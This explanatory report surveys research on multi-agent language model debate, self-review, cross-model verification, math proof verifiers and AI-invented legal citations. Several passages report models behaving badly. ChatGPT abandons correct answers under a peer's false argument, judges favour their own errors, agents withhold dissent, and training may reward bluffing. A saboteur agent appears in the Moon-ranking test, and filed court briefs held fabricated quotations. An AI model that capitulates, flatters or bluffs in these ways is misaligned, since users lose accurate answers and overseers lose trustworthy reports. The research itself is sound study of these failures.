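Hu also explains why it is hard to block bad changes of answer while keeping good ones. When asked why an ice cube melts in a hand, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that heat moves from the hand to the ice, but switched after seeing that three others had chosen the reverse. A filter could block this switch only by identifying the first answer as right, and a filter that could do that reliably would make the debate largely unnecessary. Signals such as the model's confidence and internal activity separated right from wrong first answers with scores of 0.64 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and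 1 is perfect. The models saw only how others had voted, sometimes with their confidence, so the results are about conformity, not the effect of arguments.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate questions about common sense, facts or morality. Some of the copies first read a false passage that supported a wrong answer. The models tested were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. For comparison, the researchers took a vote among three separate samples, the same number of which had read the passage. This comparison shows the effect of the discussion itself, because even without discussion, two samples that haven't read the passage can outvote one that has.

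When one copy was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the separate vote. On moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 points worse when the debaters also decided by vote, because the misinformed copy sometimes persuaded the others. That copy was no more persuasive than any other dissenter, but it disagreed more often and so had more chances to persuade another copy.

The speaking order mattered more. The copies spoke in the same order every turn. When the misinformed copy spoke last, the others adopted its answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases, compared with at most 17 per cent when it spoke first. In one version, the last speaker's answer also counted as the group's decision, so a misinformed last speaker could decide the result alone. A final vote was therefore often safer for groups with one misinformed member, by 6 to 13 points where there was a clear difference.

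Becker and colleagues also tested two simple remedies. A sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three copies had read the false passage and then voted, and it did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, after the copies had already stated their answers, never raised accuracy.

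### Saying "I agree" and changing an answer

Results differ for opinion questions. Qian had groups of two or three models discuss 50 multiple-choice questions about politics and society. The groups included several GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. In each turn, a model replied to an earlier argument, reported how much it agreed with it, and gave its current answer to the question.

Reported agreement depended heavily on the instructions. Models told to seek common ground reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3 per cent of replies, depending on the group. For models told to stress-test positions, the range was 9.5 to 19.3 per cent. The answers hardly changed, with 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of final choices matching the first ones.

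The agreement labels were meaningful. A separate judge model that read the replies without the labels usually rated the agreement the same way. In two-member debates, a model that strongly agreed with an argument after mild pushback switched its answer in 55 to 100 per cent of cases, while a model that leaned towards disagreeing almost never did. Most expressions of agreement involved no change of answer.

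In Shu's first round, 88 per cent of the verdicts didn't change either, so Qian's result conflicts with Shu's less than it seems to. The difference is that Shu counted unanimous panels and Qian counted individual answers. Opinion questions also have no correct answer for models to converge on, and a model whose partner chose the same option at the start has little reason to switch. Phrases such as "I strongly agree" in a transcript may reflect the tone of the prompt, so a reader has to compare the first and last answers to know whether debate changed anything.

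### Groups whose members hold different facts

Discussion should be more useful when the members have different information. If one copy in the library example had received the June report, discussion could have passed the information about the e-books to the others, which voting could not do.

The *hidden profile*, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, is a standard psychological test of whether groups share such facts. The facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option. Each member also has facts that no one else knows, and these point to the right option only when the group combines them. The members don't know that their information differs.

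*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) gives an example in which four agents choose between three places of refuge. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has well-supplied hotels, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails.

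One agent is also told that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third is told that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire has blocked the truck. The agents must combine these facts to rule out both the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, still reachable by its driveway.

People find such problems hard too. On three of them, human accuracy rose from 12.5 per cent before discussion to 38.5 per cent after it. People who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4 per cent. The accuracy of groups of GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent, while a single GPT-4.1 agent with all the facts reached 73.3 per cent.

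Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, and ran it on 15 models. Groups whose members each had only some of the facts scored 30.1 per cent on average, while single models with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1 per cent. Models that did well alone did not reliably do well in groups, and groups of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower than the same model did alone. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those it could usually solve with all the facts and rarely without them.

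Li and colleagues tested whether the groups were failing to share facts or failing to use them by varying the procedure for four GPT-4.1 agents on three tasks.

| Procedure | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 10.0% |
| The prompt tells agents to share all their information | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents has instructions to dissent | 49.2% |
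| Two of the four have instructions to dissent | 34.2% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |

The agents could use the facts once someone had stated them, so the main problem was that they didn't mention them. Summaries couldn't help with facts nobody had stated. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either, since accuracy was lower after 20 rounds than after 15. Larger groups gained less from talking. Groups of three improved by 35 points and groups of seven by less than one, though each group size had its own tasks and the largest groups had only five tasks.

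A newer model did much better on a similar test. In August 2026, Anthropic gave groups of four Claude agents hidden-profile problems about hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 runs per model. A majority of the group chose the right option in about 85 per cent of runs with Claude Mythos 5, compared with 17 to 36 per cent with the other models, although a single agent of those models with all the facts was right nearly every time.

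There were two options, so a single coin toss would have been right half the time. If a two-to-two tie counts as a failure, four agents each tossing their own coin would produce a correct majority in 31 per cent of runs. Most of the models did about as well as random voting or worse. The result for Mythos 5 shows that discussion among language models doesn't always fail in this way. But Anthropic's problems differ from those in HiddenBench, so Mythos 5's 85 per cent isn't directly comparable with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 67.1.

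Telling models to trust one another more would not be a safe fix. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes based on four reports, one of which sometimes contained lies. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. When only one member of a group makes a claim, the others need to accept it if it is a decisive fact and reject it if it is false, and a general instruction to be more or less sceptical can't achieve both.

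### Withheld dissent

A model that goes along with the majority in public may keep a useful fact or a correct objection from the group. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* by asking each agent the same question twice, once for an answer to share with the group and once in a separate query, where it was told that nobody would see its answer. They don't claim that the private answer is what a model really believes.

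They describe a discussion with three rates. The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway. The internalisation rate, a, is how often its private answer then moves to the majority as well. The net correction rate, γ, is how much more often open disagreement turns wrong answers into right ones than the reverse. If only a few members start out right, each round multiplies their number by about

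1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The number of correct members grows only if this is above 1, which requires c to be below γ/(γ + a). For example, if a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.55. The correct minority then grows by 16 per cent per round if agents withhold 40 per cent of their dissent, but shrinks by 17 per cent per round and eventually disappears if they withhold 70 per cent. Choi and colleagues' theory has no such threshold, because it treats right and wrong answers as equally persuasive.

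Mansuri and colleagues estimated the rates for nine models in August and September 2026. On their own hidden-profile tasks and on HiddenBench, teams further above their threshold gained less from discussion. The pattern was similar on a set of medical cases but unclear on questions that require several facts in sequence. Asking agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and asking them to value cohesion increased it.

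However, when the researchers made four of the models always state their private answers, only GPT-4o-mini improved, because the other three models' private answers already matched their public ones. Models that reason before answering withheld dissent less than the others, but they changed their private answers to match the majority more often. Switching the reasoning off made discussion more useful.

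The reasoning models also tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence with the group but used it less well. The agents communicated in short fixed lines, with a recommendation and at most one clue per round, and they might behave differently if they could argue freely.

### Ignored experts

A group can also fail to follow its best-informed member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested this with an exercise from research on human teams, in which four members rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One agent received NASA's reasoning about the items. The team's ranking error was 79 per cent larger than the expert's when the prompt didn't name the expert, and 82 per cent larger when it did. Human teams usually match their expert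 once they know who it is.

The transcripts suggest that the agents compromised too readily. In one, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because spacesuits already control temperature, and another agent proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse, and so did larger teams. Compromising may also limit sabotage, since one agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage. These teams used the older models Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

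On standard tests, mixed teams that included stronger models did better than the paper's title suggests. Each test had 100 questions.

| Test | Vote | Discussion | Discussion, with the expert named | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (exam questions) | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
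| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short of their experts. That range compares ordinary discussion with a perfect selector, which fails only when every model is wrong. Ordinary discussion did slightly worse than the best single model on four tests and ten points worse on MATH-500.

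Teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests when they were told which model was the expert. But the researchers used the answer key to identify the expert separately for each question, which a real user couldn't do. The result shows that a team can use reliable information about whom to trust well, but not that it can identify the expert unaided.

### When discussion helps

The same table contains some of the best recent evidence that discussion helps. Discussion without any hint about the expert beat a vote on all five tests, by 2 to 14 points. The teams mixed strong and weak models, so the weak ones could outvote the strong, whereas in a discussion a strong model could explain its answer. A user who knew which model was strongest could still have done as well or better by asking it alone.

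Becker and colleagues found that debate could also help when two or all three members had read the false passage. Debate with a final vote then beat the separate vote by up to 24 points. GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B benefited on all three kinds of question. Llama-3.3-70B benefited on the moral questions, and on the factual ones when every member was misinformed, but did worse with debate on the common-sense questions.

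Debate used far more computation than the vote, with 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process) per question compared with 900 to 4,800. Using the extra tokens for more votes would probably not have helped on the moral questions, because reading the false passage cut a single model's accuracy there by 57 to 81 points, so most of the additional votes would also have been wrong.

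When every model has read the same false passage, none has better information to offer, so the gain may instead come from answering again after more thought. In Shu's experiment, a second look without peers' answers produced most of the convergence. Becker and colleagues didn't test a second look alone, so we can't tell from their result how much of the gain came from the exchange.

Comparisons with equal computing budgets are rarer and have found no method that is best overall. According to Qian's survey of earlier work, Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) found that debate or other ways of combining answers performed better at some budgets, and repeated sampling at others.

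Anthropic compared two ways of using agents to search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. A team of 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview, which shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the directories assigned to the separate agents, and within those directories the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both was worthwhile. The team's work was closer to a division of labour than to a debate over one answer.

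Discussion is therefore most promising when the models differ in knowledge or ability and can recognise a good point when another makes it. Copies of a model with the same information seldom gain more from discussion than from a vote. Even when the facts are divided among the models, combining them beforehand works better, if the user can do so. On HiddenBench, one model with all the facts was right more than twice as often as a group that had to discover them through conversation.

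## Experiments that compare self-checking with verification

A critic in a critique chain has an easier task than a debater because it only has to detect when a draft is wrong, not find the right answer. Several critics in a row should therefore catch nearly every error, as long as they miss different ones.

### What three approvals are worth

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 drafts are wrong. Each of three critics passes 95 per cent of right drafts and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and users see only the drafts that all three pass. If the critics err independently, a right draft passes all three with probability 0.95³, or 85.7 per cent, and a wrong one with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. Users then see 6,859 right drafts and 16 wrong ones, so 0.2 per cent of what they see is wrong.

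Now suppose the critics share a blind spot that covers half the errors. They pass all 1,000 of these wrong drafts. They treat the other 1,000 as before and pass eight. Users see the same 6,859 right drafts but 1,008 wrong ones, so 12.8 per cent of the drafts they see are wrong.

| Critics who must all approve | Wrong drafts among those approved, independent critics | Wrong drafts among those approved, shared blind spot | Right drafts that survive |
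|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| One | 5.0% | 13.6% | 95% |
| Two | 1.1% | 12.6% | 90% |
| Three | 0.2% | 12.8% | 86% |

With the blind spot, the third critic does slightly more harm than good. It stops 32 more wrong drafts but also 361 right ones. Further critics would keep rejecting right drafts and never reject the 1,000 wrong ones in the blind spot.

The blind spot also weakens each critic, which now passes 60 per cent of wrong drafts instead of 20. Three independent critics that weak would leave 5.9 per cent of approved drafts wrong, so weakness alone accounts for less than half of the 12.8 per cent. Testing the critics one at a time would not reveal whether they pass the same wrong drafts. Three critics that each pass 20 per cent of wrong drafts might all pass the same 400, which would leave 5.5 per cent of approved drafts wrong, worse than the 5.0 per cent after a single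 critic.

### Models that review their own answers

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models often failed to improve their reasoning when they reviewed it without outside feedback. A year later, Kamoi and colleagues argued that many reported successes with self-correction came from impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models. Each model answered, then reviewed and revised its answer, with no tools and no hint about whether the answer was right.

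The table gives results for two of their tests. One asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, such as "(A or not B) and (B or C)". The other is the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems. All figures are percentages of the whole test.

| Model | Formulas, before and after review | Right answers lost | Multiple choice, before and after review | Right answers lost |
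|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 2.1 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 0.0 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 0.4 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 0.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 → 100 | 0.0 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 2.9 |

Finding values that satisfy a long formula is hard, but checking them is easy, because the model can substitute them and test each part. The check needs no information beyond the question. On the multiple-choice problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected some wrong answers but changed 38 per cent of its correct ones, so its overall accuracy did not improve.

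Two judge models also rated how easy it is to check answers to each type of BBEH problem. Self-review tended to help more on the types rated easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. So the pessimism of 2023 was too general. But Stav and colleagues compared self-review only with a single first answer, not with a vote among several fresh answers, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

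Self-review becomes riskier as the first answers improve. If a model starts at 90 per cent accuracy and a review makes 5 per cent of its right answers wrong, the review has to correct 45 per cent of the wrong ones to keep accuracy from falling.

Models can also recover from mistakes that someone else has inserted into their reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found this even in models without special training in long reasoning. But an inserted error is often one that the model would not have made itself, so recovering from it is an easier test than correcting the model's own errors.

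### Judges that favour their own mistakes

Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that judge models favour text they wrote themselves. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a model's own text may be better. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this ambiguity by showing judges only wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues tested six small open models that read images, using questions about medical pictures from five datasets. Each model answered and then judged its own answer in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71 per cent of their own wrong answers. Every model then judged the wrong answers of all six, without knowing which model wrote them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, the researchers found that all six judges favoured their own errors. Their odds of accepting one were 2.3 to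 8.5 times as high as for another model's error. A judge that would accept another model's error half the time would therefore accept its own 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much. In 79 per cent of cases, the model made the same error or one compatible with it. Jin and colleagues let each model review and revise its answers for five turns. Of the answers that started out wrong, at least two thirds on every dataset ended up wrong and approved by the model, and at most 6 per cent were corrected.

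A narrower check worked better. The model compared the answer with a rival answer and wrote a neutral question about the picture that would tell them apart. A fresh copy then answered that question without seeing either answer. The check withdrew approval from 24 per cent of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also from 12 per cent of the right ones. The copies are still the same model looking at the same picture, so the check can't reveal a finding that the model can't see. These are small models on a hard task, and the best models of late 2026 may well judge pictures better, though nothing here suggests that they would stop favouring their own errors.

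### When a different or stronger critic helps

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison, with 37 open models and nine tests, in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They measured *verifier gain*, the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the made-up example, 80 per cent of all answers are right, compared with 95 per cent of those approved by one independent critic, so the gain is 15 points.

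Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked those of another model in the same family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. The more alike two models' written solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Training for reasoning made the models better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers, but also more likely to accept their own mistakes.

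This pattern may arise partly because a strong model makes few mistakes, which leaves less to correct in its own answers than in other models' answers. Strong reasoning models also check their work as they go, so another round of the same check adds little. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 per cent of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73 per cent of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1 or 2 per cent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

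Checking helped much more on logic puzzles, Sudoku and mathematics than on questions of fact, where a checker needs the same knowledge as the solver. This agrees with what Stav and colleagues found.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested newer models on longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, ten each of code, tutorials and talk scripts, and planted five errors in each. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models then reviewed them. A new Claude session found 27 per cent of the planted errors on average, about the same as Claude reviewing in the original conversation (28 per cent). GPT-5.4 found 38 to 40 per cent, depending on whether it saw the original request. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash found only 20 to 24 per cent, so review by a weaker model can catch fewer errors than review by the model that wrote the work.

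Using both critics found more errors than using either alone. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, and together they found 85, or 57 per cent. Two Claude reviews found 43 per cent. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had found errors independently, they would have found about 96 between them, so they tended somewhat to miss the same errors. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, and the mixed pair's lead of four percentage points was not significant. Its advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude rather than from the use of two different models.

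I would not lean hard on these exact figures

Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison above uses the best run. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand.

### False criticisms and right answers given up

Critics also report faults that aren't there. In Song's experiment, only about three in ten findings matched a planted error. Some of the rest may have been real faults that nobody planted, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Based on a keyword search, about 9 per cent of the other models' unmatched findings came from gaps in the critic's knowledge, mostly complaints that a tool or feature in the text did not exist. The critics' severity labels were also a poor guide, since the GPT and Gemini models called 55 per cent of their unmatched findings major or critical.

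A critic's false alarm does no harm if the writer can defend a right answer, but in 2023 ChatGPT often couldn't. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) took questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly and had a second copy argue for a wrong answer. In one, four people share seven pizzas of eight slices each, and ChatGPT correctly gave each person 14 slices. When the second copy replied that seven pizzas with eight slices each make 14 slices in total, so everyone gets four, ChatGPT apologised and agreed.

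ChatGPT gave up between 22 and more than 70 per cent of its correct answers, depending on the test. High confidence did little to prevent this. Even on school mathematics problems that it solved correctly in all nine repeated samples, it gave in 35 per cent of the time.

That model is long out of date, but newer ones still sometimes revise too readily. In the word game Codenames, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, so the problem seems specific to that model and task. A model that changes nearly every answer is probably responding to the request for changes rather than to faults in its drafts.

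### Mathematics systems with a generator and a verifier

The best results for models that check models come from mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained both to write proofs and to find faults in them. Because a verifier can invent faults, the developers added a second check on whether the reported faults were real. They also rewarded the model for finding and fixing problems before submitting a proof.

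Google DeepMind's Aletheia divides the work among a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all running on Gemini. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that the model identifies flaws in a finished solution that it missed while writing it. They suggest this may happen because a long train of thought misleadingly supports its own conclusion, or because training rewards bluffing.

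QED, an open-source system, also separates proving from checking. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave the system 18 research problems proposed by experts, and it solved five without human help. The table shows how many of the answers each system approved were also accepted by experts.

| System | Problems | Answers the system approved | What experts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős | 212, of which experts could grade 200 | 31.5% correct, 6.5% correct and to the intended question |
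| Aletheia, early 2026 | 30 olympiad-level problems | 29 | 96% |
| Aletheia, early 2026 | PhD-level exercises | Fewer than 60% of the exercises | Over 82% |
| Aletheia, two versions, February 2026 | Ten research problems (First Proof) | 12 | 9 of 12 |
| QED with GPT-5.5, 2026 | Research problems | 17 of 214 proofs | 17 of 17 |

Although the systems have similar designs, their results range from 31.5 to 100 per cent, probably largely because the share of right answers available to approve differed. In the three-critic example, only 5 per cent of the drafts that one critic passes are wrong. If only 5 per cent of the drafts had been right to begin with, 80 per cent of those it passed would be wrong. Aletheia could solve few of the Erdős problems, so most of the answers its verifier approved were flawed.

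That study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), counted 137 fundamentally flawed answers among the 200. Aletheia therefore ended with an approved but flawed answer on about 22 per cent of the problems for which it had no correct one. Repeated attempts make it more likely that a flawed answer will be approved. If each new wrong draft has a 20 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 67 per cent. A system that revises until its verifier approves an answer also selects for errors that the verifier can't detect.

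Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a different problem from the one Erdős had in mind, often a trivial one. Some of the published statements contained small errors. More often, a technical term had two accepted meanings, and Aletheia's input didn't specify which one the website used. Its verifier worked from the same wording as its generator, so it couldn't detect the mismatch. The library example involved the same mistake in a much easier subject.

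Aletheia did better in February 2026 on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the system, and both offered solutions to the same six problems. Most experts accepted four solutions from one version and five from the other. Of the three failures, one relied on an outdated meaning of a term, one was badly flawed, and one lacked detail. Counting the better solution to each problem gives six out of six, but people chose which solution was better, and some of the experts had ties to Google. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an internal OpenAI model produced about five solutions to the same ten problems that experts judged correct.

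QED's perfect record covers only 17 proofs, several of which probably prove the same result. Even with no errors in 17 proofs, the true error rate could be almost 20 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An and colleagues also don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct. The perfect record is still striking because GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs.

When An and colleagues first had one model write and check proofs in separate calls, it often missed subtle flaws. They later split the checking into narrow tasks. One stage compares the problem statement word by word with the original, because models sometimes prove an easier version, and also checks the citations and the structure of the argument. The next stage goes through the proof step by step. The final system also searches the literature, so it doesn't rely on the model's memory alone. An and colleagues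 didn't test these changes one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

Mistaken approvals matter more in long projects, because later steps build on earlier ones. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Danus and Ansatz, that store intermediate results for later use once a language model has reviewed them. If each stored result has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an argument that needs 50 of them has a 39 per cent chance of resting on at least one error. A check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement is therefore very useful in such projects.

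### Running code

Running a program shows only what it does on the inputs tested, but that can be enough to pick a right answer out of many wrong ones. If a model solves a problem only 5 per cent of the time, 40 samples contain at least one correct solution 87 per cent of the time. A reliable test would find that solution, whereas a vote would almost certainly miss it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that this is why extra samples help so much in mathematics and programming.

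Most test suites cover only a few of the possible inputs. For example, a program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028, but fails for 2100. A model that leaves out the rule about centuries when it writes the program may well leave it out again when it writes the tests. Random inputs help, but not reliably. If a bug affects 1 per cent of inputs, 100 random tests miss it 37 per cent of the time.

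The tests can also be wrong. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 50 open problems, each with a program that checks solutions. In July 2026 its makers removed two because the programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Such programs exist only where a solution is an object that a computer can inspect, and most open problems in mathematics require a general proof instead.

Code helps only with errors that it can prevent or detect. When Google's researchers gave Aletheia access to Python, its calculation errors fell only slightly. They concluded that the underlying model, Gemini, already calculated well.

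### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean gives the strongest guarantee of any check here, since it accepts no faulty step, however many models believe the step is correct. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) translated seven theorems from two research papers into Lean and proved all of them without leaving gaps to fill later. The theorems covered four Erdős problems, including one that Aletheia had first solved in ordinary mathematical prose.

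Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so the statement "a − b is never negative" is easy to prove for all natural numbers. A reader who assumes ordinary subtraction would think the statement is false. Contradictory assumptions are even worse, because any conclusion follows from them.

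The Erdős study shows that this is a practical worry. Many of the published problems are flawed when read literally, and Lean would accept a formal proof of the literal version. For example, Aletheia correctly solved Problem 75 as the website stated it. The website had copied the problem accurately from a paper by Erdős, but the paper's wording was wrong, and only outside experts noticed. Lean also can't establish whether a result is new, which took the researchers longer than anything else.

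A failure to produce a formal proof is weak evidence of an error. *FrontierMath Erdős* points out that a model may find a correct argument and still be unable to formalise it. Aristotle, a commercial system for writing Lean proofs, failed on both papers that LeanMarathon completed. When the Erdős study appeared in January 2026, Lean's libraries held only a tiny part of the research literature, so many proofs relied on results that the libraries lacked.

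### Opening the source

Looking up a source can bring in facts that no model in the group has. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared unaided self-correction with correction that used outside resources. Both led to improvements, but the gains from outside resources were steadier.

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, because the source doesn't contain the claim, or because the source contains the claim but is wrong. Search mostly fixes the first problem. Without search, a model asked about a type of knot cited a nonexistent paper on knot invariants, complete with journal and page numbers. After Google trained Aletheia to search the web, such inventions became much rarer, and subtler errors replaced them. In one answer, Aletheia attributed a "classical result" on prime factors to a real 1976 paper by Galambos that doesn't contain the result.

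An and colleagues found the same problem in newer models. They report, without giving an exact figure, that a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had errors when there was no separate citation check. QED therefore compares the exact wording of each cited theorem with its source. A critic that only confirms a paper exists would have accepted the Galambos citation.

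If another language model reads the source, it can misread the passage in the same way as the writer. The source may also be wrong. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, models readily followed false passages. In the library example, a web search that found ten news stories repeating the two totals would have made the wrong answer look better supported.

### What each check can catch

The checks differ most in what they consult, and that largely determines which shared errors they can expose.

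| Check | What it consults | Shared errors it can catch | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model reviews its answer | The question and the draft | Slips it doesn't repeat, and breaches of rules stated in the question | False premises and gaps in its knowledge |
| A different model reviews the answer | The same text, with different training | Errors that only the first model and its relatives learned | Errors that both learned, and false premises in the question |
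| A verifier with separate, narrow tasks | The original problem, the proof and sometimes the literature | Altered problem statements and many faulty steps | Misreadings that writer and verifier share |
| Running code | The computer's output on chosen inputs | Calculation and programming errors that the tests reach | Untested inputs and a wrong specification |
| A proof checker | A formal statement and fixed rules of logic | Any invalid step, even one that every model believes | A formal statement that doesn't express the intended claim |
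| Searching for a cited source | A catalogue or the web | Invented references | Real sources that don't support the claim |
| Reading the cited passage | The source's own words | Misquotations, and premises that the source contradicts | Errors in the source and in the reading of it |
| Going to the original record or measuring again | The records or the thing itself | False premises about the facts, such as the library's two totals | Faulty records or measurements, and wrong conclusions from sound ones |

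## Shared errors in real use

Outside experiments, a shared error is recorded only after someone finds it. Some of the best records come from courts, mathematicians and conference organisers, because other people read the finished work and can compare it with a law report, a proof or another reviewer's opinion. The useful details are who or what wrote the text, what checked it, and what sources the checker used, but often nobody recorded them.

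### Invented quotations in two court filings

In September 2025 the California Court of Appeal, in *Noland v. Land* (2025), upheld a decision against a woman who had sued her former employer. The court also fined her lawyer $10,000, in the state's first published opinion on citations invented by AI, according to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion* (2025). University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel's AI Hallucinations?* (2025) reports that 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in the lawyer's opening brief were invented. The ruling, as quoted in *ai sanctions reach ca* (2025), a post on a California appeals blog, adds that many of the cited cases did not discuss the topics for which the brief cited them, and that a few did not exist.

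Accounts differ on how the lawyer produced the brief. Mixon (2025), in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, reports that the lawyer used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok to catch errors. According to another Daily Journal article, the lawyer used all four programs for drafting. If so, the brief may have had no AI check. Mixon's version is more likely to be right because Mixon is a managing attorney at the court that decided the case, and the Wisconsin account also says that ChatGPT did the editing.

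If Mixon is right, three models from three companies reviewed the brief, and 21 false quotations still reached the court. Bad luck is a poor explanation, because if each model had independently caught half of the false quotations, one in eight would have survived all three. The draft would have needed about 168 false quotations to leave 21, but the filed brief contained only 23 quotations in total. Either the models tended to miss the same false quotations, they never checked for them, or the lawyer ignored their warnings. Mixon writes that the programs amplified one another's fabrications, but the outcome alone can't show that.

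Most of the false quotations were attributed to real cases, so checking that each case existed would not have exposed them. Someone had to open the cases and look for the quoted words. The court did this, but the opposing lawyers did not, and the court denied them an award of fees. The theory of debate before a judge relies on opponents to find the false step. These lawyers had every reason to look for faults and could have found the false quotations with an ordinary legal database.

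In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal case in Los Angeles, a lawyer admitted in a declaration quoted by the ABA Journal to preparing an outline with Google Gemini and two legal research products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. The lawyer sent the outline to a second firm, which worked it into a brief. The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to settle a dispute over evidence. Wilner wrote in his May 2025 order that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the citations. The lawyers at the second firm did not know that the outline had been prepared with AI and did not ask.

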